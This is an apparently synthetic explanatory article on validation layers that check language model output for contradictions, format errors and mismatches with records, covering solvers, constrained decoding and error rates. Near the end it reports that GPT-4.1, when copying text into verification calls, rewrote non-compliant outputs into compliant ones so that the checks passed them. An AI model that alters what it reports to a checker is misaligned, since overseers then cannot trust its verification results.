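# Validation Layers for Catching Logical Inconsistency in Language Model Output

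## Logical inconsistency and the layers that check for it

A validation layer is software that checks a language model's output before anyone relies on it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contradicts itself, the records it is based on or the rules it describes. A validation layer compares the text with a required format, stored data, written rules or the model's other answers. It then lets the text through, sends it back for correction or blocks it.

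In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer after its chatbot contradicted its website and nobody caught the error. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day he looked on the airline's website for a bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that ruled out requests made after travel. An Air Canada agent had put the bereavement fare at about $380 each way. Moffatt trusted the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for a refund of the difference on November 17. The airline refused, though one of its representatives conceded in February 2023 that the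 chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a language model wrote the reply. Either way, the chatbot and a page one click away contradicted each other about the same rule.

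### Why a model offers no guarantee

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

No term in that product measures whether the ninth sentence agrees with the second, or with a refund policy stored on another computer. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes the process as local, with no commitment to an overall plan. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* that learning to predict the next word does not ensure logical reasoning. Models often stay consistent anyway, presumably because most of the text they learn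 from is consistent, and a model that drafts its reasoning before answering has a chance to catch a mistake. But this tendency is hard to rely on for any one customer. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that accuracy describes many outputs taken together, so even 99.9% accuracy does not establish that a particular answer is correct.

A validation layer tests an individual answer. In the notation of *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a model M turns a prompt x into an output y, and a guardrail G turns y into the text the user sees, so the user receives G(M(x)) instead of M(x). AWS's developer documentation, *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, describes how this works in a running product. If an answer passes, the application shows it to the user. If the answer breaks a rule, the application sends it back to the model along with the rule, then tests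 the new version. If several rewrites fail, the application shows a fallback message. The AWS checker only reports what it finds, so the developer has to program each of these steps.

Kong and colleagues use Sudoku to explain why a simpler program can check a more capable one. Filling in a hard grid may take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes very little work. They recommend outside checks where someone can state the hard rules, where checking takes little work compared with solving, and where violations are expensive. Refund policies mostly fit that description.

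### Five kinds of inconsistency

Researchers have no agreed definition of consistency. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues call a model consistent if it doesn't contradict itself, a knowledge base or logical rules. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for inconsistency within single answers, and also count reasoning as inconsistent when its evidence doesn't support its conclusion. Together, these definitions cover five kinds of inconsistency, all of which can occur in response to a single refund request.

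Suppose an online shop sells a jacket for $120. Its records show that the customer paid by card and the jacket was delivered on March 1. The shop's policy is to refund items returned within 30 days of delivery, except final-sale items. Refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card. (This payment rule comes from a benchmark for customer-service agents; *interwhen* (2026) turns it into a code check and has the system abstain if the output does not comply.) On March 20, the customer writes to the shop's assistant, which runs on a language model.

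The assistant might promise the full $120 at the start of its reply and $100 at the end. Wang and colleagues define this kind of contradiction within one answer as incompatible claims about the same object, value or conclusion, under the same conditions, that the answer leaves unresolved. "You will get $120, or $100 if the tags are missing" is not a contradiction, because the two amounts apply under different conditions. A checker needs only the answer to detect this kind of fault.

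If the assistant writes that the jacket arrived on February 10, the answer may read well on its own, and the error shows up only when the answer is compared with the delivery record. A lenient comparison requires only that the answer not conflict with stored records. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states a stricter requirement, that the knowledge base logically imply every answer. If the record doesn't mention neighbours, "The courier left the parcel with a neighbour" passes the lenient test but fails the strict one.

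An offer to pay the refund into a friend's bank account breaks a written rule. The Air Canada chatbot's reply also contradicted the airline's published policy. Unlike a record, which holds one fact about one order, a rule covers every order, so a checker has to work out which conditions and exceptions apply before it can compare the reply with the rule.

Two answers can contradict each other even though each looks fine alone. Suppose a customer asks on Monday whether a return on March 25 is still possible, and the assistant says yes. On Tuesday the customer asks whether March 25 is too late, and the assistant says yes again. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested for this with 350 questions, each in an original form and four rewordings whose right answers follow from the original's. For instance, some rewordings used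 double negation, and others replaced "if it rains, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the originals correctly but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of the questions. The second figure requires the answers to be correct, not just consistent, so it doesn't measure contradictions directly. But the two figures together show that the model contradicted itself on at least 12.3% of the questions, because it got the original right and at least one rewording wrong.

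The last kind is a conclusion that does not follow from its reasons. In "You paid by card, so you are entitled to a refund", both statements are true of this customer and consistent with the shop's files, but the second does not follow from the first. Because there is no contradiction, a checker that looks only for contradictions will pass the sentence. The error matters because the same reasoning would justify a refund for the next customer, who also paid by card and wants to return a coat after 60 days.

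### Consistency, truth, completeness and relevance

When two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false. A checker can establish this without determining which one, so consistency checks are useful in the many settings where no right answer is available to compare against.

Consistent output can still be false. Suppose the courier's scanner logged the jacket as delivered on March 1, but the customer received it on March 5 and asks for a refund on April 2. The assistant refuses, citing the 30-day limit and the recorded delivery date, which was 32 days earlier. The refusal would pass all five checks because it agrees with itself, the record, the policy and anything the assistant told the customer earlier, and its conclusion follows from the stated reasons. It is still wrong, because only 28 days have passed since the customer received the jacket.

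Agreement among a model's own answers is no more reliable as a sign of truth. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on invented certification rules whose exceptions had their own exceptions. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged 7 of 68 cases. Ten more runs of each of those seven cases produced 70 wrong verdicts, so a consistency check that repeated the question would have found complete agreement. By April, most of these failures had disappeared, though the model name was the same. The authors work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine as the alternative, so they have a stake in the comparison, although the disappearance of most failures does not favor their product.

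An answer can be true but incomplete. If a customer asks before buying a jacket whether it can be returned if it doesn't fit, the assistant might answer, "Yes, we give refunds on returned jackets." The shop does give refunds, but the answer omits the time limit, so a customer who relies on it and returns the jacket on day 40 gets nothing. AWS has a separate verdict for answers that hold under some conditions and fail under others, and describes it as "not wrong, but it's incomplete". A checker that offers only pass and fail has to give such answers one of those two verdicts.

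An answer can also be true and consistent but irrelevant. For example, a customer might ask whether it is too late to return the jacket, and the assistant might explain that refunds go to the original card or a gift card. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks ignore text unrelated to the policy and cannot detect an off-topic answer. They can also approve a claim without testing a fact it depends on. In the page's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late, and the checker may rule the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

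### Entailment, solvers and two sorts of checker

In logic, a set of premises entails a conclusion when no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. A set of statements is contradictory when no possible situation makes all of them true. Premises therefore entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the conclusion's denial together form a contradiction, so a program that detects contradictions can also test for entailment.

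Such a program is a solver. The usual kind in this field is an SMT solver, short for "satisfiability modulo theories", which handles arithmetic as well as logic; Z3 is a widely used one. It takes a list of conditions and searches for values that satisfy all of them at once. For the jacket on March 20, the list could read:

- if days ≤ 30 and final_sale is false, then refund is true
- days = 19
- final_sale is false

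To test whether the customer is entitled to a refund, the checker adds the denial, "refund is false". No values now satisfy the list, so the premises entail the refund. If the shop has no record of whether the jacket was a final-sale item, the third line is removed. The solver can then satisfy the remaining premises with final_sale true and refund false, or with refund true, so they neither entail the refund nor contradict it. The example with refund false shows that somebody needs to look up whether the jacket was a final-sale item.

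Formalization is the translation of ordinary language into lines like these, and it is often done by a language model. A translation is faithful when it keeps the meaning of the original, including any mistakes. If it is unfaithful, the verdict is still exact, but it applies to a different statement from the original.

A solver is one example of a deterministic checker, which uses ordinary code or logic and always gives the same verdict for the same input. A model-based checker gets its verdict from a language model or another trained model. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a trade-off between the two. Model-based checkers can handle almost any text, but they are prone to error and can be influenced by how plausible an answer sounds. Code is reliable where it applies, but it usually covers little and takes work to write for each task.

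A deterministic checker always gives the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a mathematics checker that always accepted answers off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

Contradictions are among the harder faults for model-based checkers to find. Wang and colleagues had human annotators label faults in 2,500 answers to questions about images, then compared five models with those labels. One model, Hy3, caught 83% of the answers that had leaked the model's drafting notes, and nearly all the answers it flagged for this were flagged correctly. It caught about 70% of the answers with contradictions, but slightly more than half of those it flagged were false alarms. Hy3 read the text without the images, which may have lowered its accuracy, and the researchers had deliberately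 included many disputed answers. Still, they found that judgments on contradictions were generally less reliable and varied more across the models. Leaked notes tend to have recognizable wording, whereas finding a contradiction requires comparing the meanings of sentences that may be far apart.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can err in two directions. It makes a false approval when it passes a wrong answer, and a false rejection when it does not pass a right one. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and staff later compare the checker's verdicts with the truth:

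| | Checker passes it | Checker does not pass it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 68 | 12 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 4 (false approvals) | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Recall is the share of right answers that the checker passes, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Precision is the share of passed answers that are right, here 68 of 72, or about 94%. Without the checker, customers would have received right answers 80% of the time. But the checker also leaves 28 customers without an immediate answer, 12 of whom would have received a right one.

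Neither precision nor recall is very informative alone. A checker that passes every answer has perfect recall but stops no errors, and a checker that rejects almost everything could still have perfect precision if the few answers it passes are correct.

Precision also depends on the model behind the checker. Write r for the share of answers that are right, a for the share of wrong answers the checker passes (4 of 20, or 0.20) and b for the share of right answers it stops (12 of 80, or 0.15). Then

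precision = r(1 − b) / [r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a].

With r at 0.80, this gives the 94% above. If the same checker is used with a weaker model that is right only 40% of the time, it passes 34 right answers and 12 wrong ones out of 100, and precision falls to about 74%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore a poor guide to precision in a new deployment unless the vendor also reports how often the underlying model was right.

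Most published error rates come from training models on mathematics and programming, where the checker compares an answer with a known solution. A customer-service checker rarely has one, so these figures are a better guide to typical patterns of error than to the rates to expect. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based mathematics checkers and found precision above 99% but average recall of only 86%. Such checkers can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the stored one. One may reject "3 hours" because the answer key has "180 minutes", just as a crude date check would reject "the first of March" when the database holds 2026-03-01. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones.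 A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

It would be easy to conclude that code is too strict and models too lenient. Gupta and Joshi argue against that reading: the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it. Software tests are code too, and they mostly err by accepting faulty programs that happen to pass. *FinVerBench* (2026) found something similar in financial statements. A program that tested 15 accounting relationships, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity, raised no false alarms on clean statements. Even at its most sensitive setting it caught only 52.8% of the errors that the researchers had planted. It found every mismatch between linked statements, because its rules covered those links, and 14.2% of the errors in year-over-year figures. (The paper calls the 52.8% "recall",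 counting errors caught instead of right answers passed. Both usages are common, so it pays to check which one a paper means.)

Better engineering can often reduce both kinds of error at once, up to a point. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that for some policies no program can block every forbidden output while passing every permitted one, and that this limit also applies to guards that are themselves language models. The result does not apply to a fixed list of banned phrasings, and the paper sets no minimum on average error, so a checker may still be accurate enough for everyday use. Where the limit applies, whoever sets the policy has to choose which mistakes to tolerate, and the paper recommends making that choice openly. For the shop, a false rejection uses up a few minutes of an employee's time and some of the customer's patience, while a false approval may commit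 the shop to a promise that a tribunal will enforce.

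## Checks of format and recorded data

Many answers from language models go to another program before anyone reads them. A company might have a model read its suppliers' invoices and pass the amounts to its payment software. The software can't use prose, so the developer asks the model for JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. For an invoice with two items, the model might return {"items": [40, 35], "total": 75}.

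A schema is a formal description of the fields such an output must contain, and JSON Schema is the usual language for writing one. The schema for this invoice could require a list with at least one number and a total no lower than zero, and it could forbid any other field. A schema validator is a deterministic checker that tests the finished output against each requirement. It would reject an answer without a total, or one with the total in quotation marks, because JSON treats a quoted value as text and the payment software needs a number.

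Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 hand-made tasks in which the output had to match a schema. Depending on the model, it matched in 79% to 100% of the tasks. Two of the models failed on a receipt because they wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98".

### Constrained decoding

A validator can reject a bad output only after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents the format error from occurring, by removing every token that cannot lead to a valid output. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that runs once per token. In the invoice example it works like this:

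1. The engine, which is the program that applies the schema, works out how far the output has got. It might have reached the point just after "total":, where a number has to follow.
2. The engine marks each token in the model's vocabulary as allowed or forbidden. These marks make up the mask.
3. The model computes a probability for every token, as it always does.
4. The engine sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, and the program picks from the rest.
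5. The chosen token joins the output and the loop starts again. The token that ends the output stays forbidden until every required field is in place.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express the fourth step as a formula:

P_C(token) = P(token) × m(token) / Z

Here m is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the sum of the model's probabilities for the allowed tokens. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

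Suppose the model has reached the total and gives 60% to 75, 30% to a quotation mark and 10% to 85. The mask removes the quotation mark, so Z is 0.70, and the probabilities of 75 and 85 rise to 86% and 14%. Without the mask, a validator would stop 30 outputs in 100 and pass 60 right ones and 10 wrong ones. With the mask, all 100 pass and 14 of them are wrong. Precision is 86% either way, but more wrong totals reach the payment software. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that constraints do harm when they "convert visible format failures into valid wrong decisions".

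A vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, so testing each one at every step would be slow. Outlines, an early engine, converts the schema beforehand into a finite-state machine, which is a chart of positions with the tokens allowed at each. JSON can nest objects to any depth, and XGrammar, a widely used engine from 2024, tracks this nesting with a stack. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2* that the current position alone determines whether most tokens are allowed. XGrammar checks those tokens in advance and, while the model writes, tests only the few that depend on the wider context.

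### Coverage and speed

The guarantee of valid output depends on how much of JSON Schema the engine supports, and JSON Schema has keywords for many kinds of constraints, from list lengths to text patterns. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six engines in January 2025. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted without an error, and for how many of those it then produced valid output. The table gives their results for a set of function calls, in which a model fills in the inputs to another program, and for a set of large GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

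| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model and the others with a small Llama model, so its valid-output figures are not directly comparable with theirs. It rejected 91% of the large schemas but produced valid output for all the rest. XGrammar accepted far more, but produced valid output for fewer than half of those. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 of the 45 categories and Guidance in one. An engine that skips a requirement without warning can produce invalid output that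 the developer assumes is valid, so it is worth running an ordinary validator on the output as well. All six engines have had nearly two years of development since then, so the table may no longer rank them correctly.

Speed varied just as much. On the function calls, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 15.4 milliseconds per token by itself, about 30 with Outlines or llama.cpp, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance adds text without running the model when only one continuation is valid, as in the middle of a required field name. Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

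Preparation time matters most for agents, which may have hundreds of tools to choose from and a different selection for each request. Li and colleagues report that XGrammar takes more than a second to prepare such a request, while XGrammar-2, their successor to it, takes about 10 milliseconds because it reuses the parts that requests have in common. In their tests, the whole system ran at most 6% slower with constraints than without.

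Other groups' measurements are somewhat less favorable to this family of engines. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) reports that a recent version of XGrammar cut a small model's output by 10% to 15% when it served 32 requests at once. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that JSON constraints slowed vLLM, a program for running models, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. That is still far below the doubling Geng and colleagues measured for the slower engines.

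### Whether format constraints lower accuracy

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) traces the worry about accuracy to a 2024 report by Tam and colleagues that models gave fewer correct answers when they had to use a structured format. Much of the later disagreement comes from failing to separate asking for JSON, which changes the prompt, from constrained decoding, which changes which tokens the model can pick.

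Lee and colleagues gave six open-weight models the same prompts with and without the mask to separate its effect from that of asking for a format. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Two closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost no accuracy on average.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the mask does no harm at all in a fair comparison. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning, and the right answer is among the outputs that the schema allows. Then the mask never removes a token of the right answer, and at each step it divides that token's probability by a Z of at most 1:

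P_C(right answer) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(right answer)

For the invoice total, this raises 0.60 to 0.60/0.70. In their experiments on open models, masked output matched or beat unmasked output when the prompt and format were the same. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the schema also contained information about the answer, for instance that it must have exactly four letters. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found a similar pattern on about 100 JSON tasks, where a mask for general JSON syntax helped and one built from each task's schema helped more.

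The proof depends on what counts as a right answer. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write "89,000" where the schema allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model might then add an extra zero and write 890000. A person would have accepted "89,000". But Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format, so by their scoring "89,000" was already wrong and the mask has not lowered accuracy. Their proof also assumes that the mask does not restrict the reasoning. If it does, they say, accuracy could rise or fall.

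The measurements also conflict. Geng and colleagues saw an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rise from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that the mask lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size and by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, while asking for JSON without the mask had little effect. The schema may explain the difference. Geng and colleagues used one with a reasoning field before the answer field, and a model without such a field has to answer before it has worked anything out.

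Room to reason seems to matter a great deal. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked for JSON in the prompt, without a mask, on hard competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7%, against 89.3% in free text, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. The same Haiku model lost no accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The instructions may explain the difference. Fan's were 1,774 characters long and required several fields of explanation, and Fan found that accuracy fell further with more complex schemas. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the length limit before they were finished. When Haiku reasoned in plain text and put the result into JSON afterwards, it scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once. Stronger models can lose accuracy too. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

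A developer who wants valid JSON and good answers should therefore let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a single-pass method for this that added fewer than 15 tokens. Results differed between Llama and Qwen, which is a reason to test each model separately.

The schema also needs to let the model indicate that no value fits. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes a test in which the mask allowed only names from a fixed list of tools. One small model's reliability score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the mask led it to name a tool when none was suitable. An invoice schema that requires an order number would create the same problem for an invoice without one, which the developer can avoid by allowing an empty value.

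### An invoice in three versions

Output in a valid format can still contain wrong values. Suppose the supplier's invoice lists items at $40 and $35 and a total of $75. The table shows three outputs that a model might produce from it.

| Output | Format | Sum | Comparison with the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 40 and 35, total 85 | Passes | Fails (the items add up to 75) | Total is wrong |
| Items 40 and 45, total 85 | Passes | Passes | One item and the total are wrong |
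| Items 40 and 35, total 75 | Passes | Passes | All values match |

A few lines of code can catch the bad sum by adding up the items on the invoice and comparing the result with the total. The developer has to write these lines separately, because JSON Schema has no keyword for adding up fields. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) describes a system that tests rules beyond the grammar while the model is still writing, and makes the model try again when a rule fails. On its most complex test set, the system took about seven times as long as a plain grammar mask when the model was very small, and less than twice as long when it was large. Adding up a finished invoice takes almost no time by comparison.

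A failed sum check means something is wrong, but it doesn't identify which number to change. The model may have correctly copied a supplier's addition error. Or the invoice may include a $10 delivery charge that the schema has no field for, and 85 is the right total. The code should also count in whole cents, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. For example, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so an exact comparison fails.

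The output with the $45 item passes the sum check because its two wrong numbers are consistent. Only a comparison with the invoice can reveal the errors. A simple comparison searches the invoice text for each number in the output, and here it would find neither 45 nor 85. But it would pass an output that swapped the two items' prices, since both prices appear on the invoice.

Errors like this are common. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, had 21 models extract data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked first overall. Its output matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its outputs were right in every field. Some of that gap comes from strict scoring, which marks "United States" as wrong if the answer key has "American". (The researchers' company,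 JigsawStack, has its own model in sixth place.)

Constrained decoding doesn't enforce content that the schema doesn't require. With it, all five of Chavan's models produced valid output on every task. On a task to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model called only the search tool, and its output passed because the schema required at least one call. Another model called both tools, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

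### Checking free text against records

Free text has no named fields, so a checker has to find the claims before it can look anything up. Take the sentence "Your jacket arrived on February 10", which the online shop's assistant might write to a customer whose jacket arrived on March 1. Checking it takes four steps:

1. Extract the claim. A language model usually does this, and turns the sentence into a small record with an item (jacket), an event (delivery) and a date (February 10).
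2. Match the entity. The checker has to link "your jacket" to a particular order, such as number 5127.
3. Query the database for the delivery date of order 5127.
4. Compare the two dates.

The same steps work with a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in "order 5127, delivered on, March 1". Querying the graph is more reliable than extracting the claim from the assistant's output. If the extraction is wrong, the checker correctly evaluates a claim that the assistant never made.

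The comparison also requires someone to specify which relations allow only one value. A parcel has one delivery date, so a record of March 1 contradicts a sentence that gives February 10. A jacket can come in several colors, so a record that it comes in green does not contradict the sentence "It comes in blue".

The query may also find nothing. Suppose the assistant writes "We have refunded your order" and the database has no record of a refund. If the shop's software records each refund as it pays it, the validation layer can treat the claim as false. This is the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the database is false. The open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, suits a product catalog, where nobody may have entered that a jacket is waterproof.

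A missing record is evidence that a claim is false, and its strength depends on how complete the records are. Write p for the chance that the claim is true before the lookup, and c for the share of true facts of this kind that the database contains. If the database has no false entries, then after an empty lookup

P(true | no record) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

Suppose nine in ten of the assistant's claims are true. If the database contains 99% of the true facts, an empty lookup lowers the chance that a claim is true from 90% to 8%. If it contains only half of them, the chance falls to 82%. A checker that treated every missing record as a contradiction would do well on refunds but produce mostly false rejections on the catalog. It is safer to give the checker a third verdict, "no record", and decide how to handle it for each table.

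Constraint languages give developers a standard way to specify what records should look like. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2017, does for graphs roughly what JSON Schema does for JSON. A SHACL rule could require every completed order to have exactly one delivery date, later than the order date. If the delivery date is missing, SHACL reports a violation, so for this purpose it treats the graph as complete. OWL, the Consortium's language for defining concepts, makes the open-world assumption, which means that a fact missing from the graph may still be true. Given the same rule and missing date, an OWL program infers that a delivery date exists but is unknown.

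A developer can test the assistant's sentence with SHACL by replacing the stored date with the claimed one in a copy of the graph. If the customer ordered the jacket on February 20, the claimed delivery date of February 10 breaks the rule about dates. The claim passes if the customer ordered it in January, and then only the lookup shows that it is wrong.

A record may also be out of date. Suppose the shop raises a price from $120 to $130 in the morning, but the checker's copy of the database updates overnight. Until then, the checker rejects the right price and approves the old one. If the time of the last update is stored with each record, the checker can treat an old record as missing.

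A checker that compares a model's output with recorded data has to account for units. "$120" could mean US or Canadian dollars. If the output gives a weight of 2.2 pounds and the recorded weight is 1 kilogram, the checker has to convert the pounds to 0.998 kilograms and allow for rounding. The allowance should vary by field, because a 0.2% difference is harmless in a parcel's weight but is an error in a refund amount.

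Ambiguous names are harder to handle. If the customer has ordered two jackets, "Your jacket arrived on March 1" may be true of only one. A checker that takes the first order it finds may use the wrong jacket's record, so it should request the order number or return no verdict. One company can also appear under several spellings. When Chavan first compared extracted values with the expected ones character by character, 10 of the apparent errors were harmless differences such as "TechCorp Inc." and "TechCorp Inc". Ignoring punctuation removed these false alarms, but a checker that did the same with prices would treat 4.98 and 498 as equal.

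### Text similarity and negation

Some checkers skip extraction and measure how closely an answer resembles a stored text. A common score is 2s / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of words in the two texts and s is the number they share. Singh and colleagues remove punctuation and words like "the", then use this score to give partial credit.

This approach handles negation poorly. Suppose the shop's policy reads "Items on final sale are not refundable", and the assistant writes "Items on final sale are refundable." The texts have seven and six words and share six, so the score is 12/13, or 0.92. The correct answer "We never refund final sale items" shares only three words with the policy and scores 0.46. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct answer would also accept the false one.

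Many systems instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Embeddings handle rewording much better, but a sentence and its negation also tend to have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject and use nearly the same words. Similarity is useful for finding the policy passage to compare an answer with, but deciding whether the two agree requires a checker that tests for entailment or contradiction.

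### Learning checks from labelled outputs

Somebody has to write all these checks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built AutoPyVerifier to hand that work to a language model, which learns from outputs already labelled right or wrong. Each check is a short function in the programming language Python that returns true or false, and a final rule, usually that all of them must return true, decides whether the output passes. The search for a good set of checks runs as follows:

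1. The model reads the task description and labelled examples, and drafts several small sets of checks.
2. The program runs each set on the labelled outputs and computes its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are.
3. The program picks the set with the highest value of F1 + α × exploration − β × size + γ × feasibility. Exploration is √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)), where T counts all the picks so far and t the picks of this set, so it favors sets that the search has neglected. Size is the number of checks. Feasibility is 1 if the set judges more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones correctly, and 0 otherwise.
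4. The model reads the code of that set along with examples of its false approvals and false rejections, and writes a diagnosis of loopholes and overly strict rules.
5. In a second call, the model uses the diagnosis to write up to three revised sets, which join the pool.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for 20 rounds, then returns the set of checks with the best F1, or a smaller set if its score is close. The final sets contained one to six checks.

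The largest gain came on a benchmark of function calls for tasks such as booking flights and hotels. GPT-5.4 wrote checks for the outputs of an older model, GPT-4.1, and the search raised the checks' F1 from 30.1 to 85.1. The second figure is probably too high, because it is the best result from a grid of 27 settings of α, β and γ, apparently scored on the same labelled outputs that guided the search.

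The researchers then applied the same checks, unchanged, to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first draft and the final set both scored 49.7, so the search had gained nothing for this model. The first drafts by three other models also scored exactly 49.7, as would happen if all of them gave nearly every output the same verdict. Checks by Gemini 3.1 Pro did carry over, and improved from 23.7 to 74.3. One of them requires a successful taxi search if the customer mentioned a taxi, which is a sensible rule whatever model wrote the output. Another rejects any final message with a phrase such as "could you provide", and a model that words its requests differently could easily get around it. A shop that changes the model behind its assistant should therefore retest learned checks on freshly labelled outputs.

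Although the checks are written in Python, they also depend on a language model to extract the fields they read, so an extraction error can still produce a wrong verdict. One of the best checks for mathematics compares the answer with the known solution, which a deployed system won't have.

### Combining code with a model's judgment

AutoPyVerifier needs labelled outputs for each task, but many instructions are new with every request. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a system that writes its checks for each request. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to reply in under 100 words, include the order number and keep a friendly tone. NSVIF has a language model split this into three requirements and write a logical formula that connects them. The model writes Python code to check the word limit and the order number, and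 a short question about the tone for a language model to answer. The solver Z3 combines the results according to the formula, and NSVIF reports which requirement failed and why. If the code for a requirement still crashes after several repairs, a language model judges that requirement instead.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 pairs of instructions and outputs. The output followed the instruction in 391 pairs and did not in 429. GPT-4.1, when asked directly whether each output complied, wrongly approved 347 and wrongly rejected two. NSVIF, also running on GPT-4.1, wrongly approved 23 and wrongly rejected 18. Its F1 was 94.8%, against 69.1% for the direct question. When the researchers kept the formula and the solver but had the model judge every requirement, F1 was 84.0%, so splitting the instruction into requirements and checking some of them with code both contributed. Much of the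 difference came from word limits, because GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the length of a text, whereas code counts the words. The benchmark suits NSVIF, since the researchers built it themselves from English writing tasks and code can test eight of its ten types of requirement.

In all 23 false approvals, GPT-4.1 had to copy the output into the call that ran the check, and it changed the text into a version that complied. The code then correctly approved the altered text, but the original did not comply. A program that passes the original text directly to the check would avoid this.

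NSVIF also needs a capable model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, its F1 was 37.3%, well below the 66.6% the same model reached when asked directly. GPT-4o-mini found all the requirements in 734 of the 820 instructions, but in 508 it misclassified at least one. It often treated a text's topic as something to test with code, and wrote checks that only searched for a word such as "education".

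## Checks against written rules

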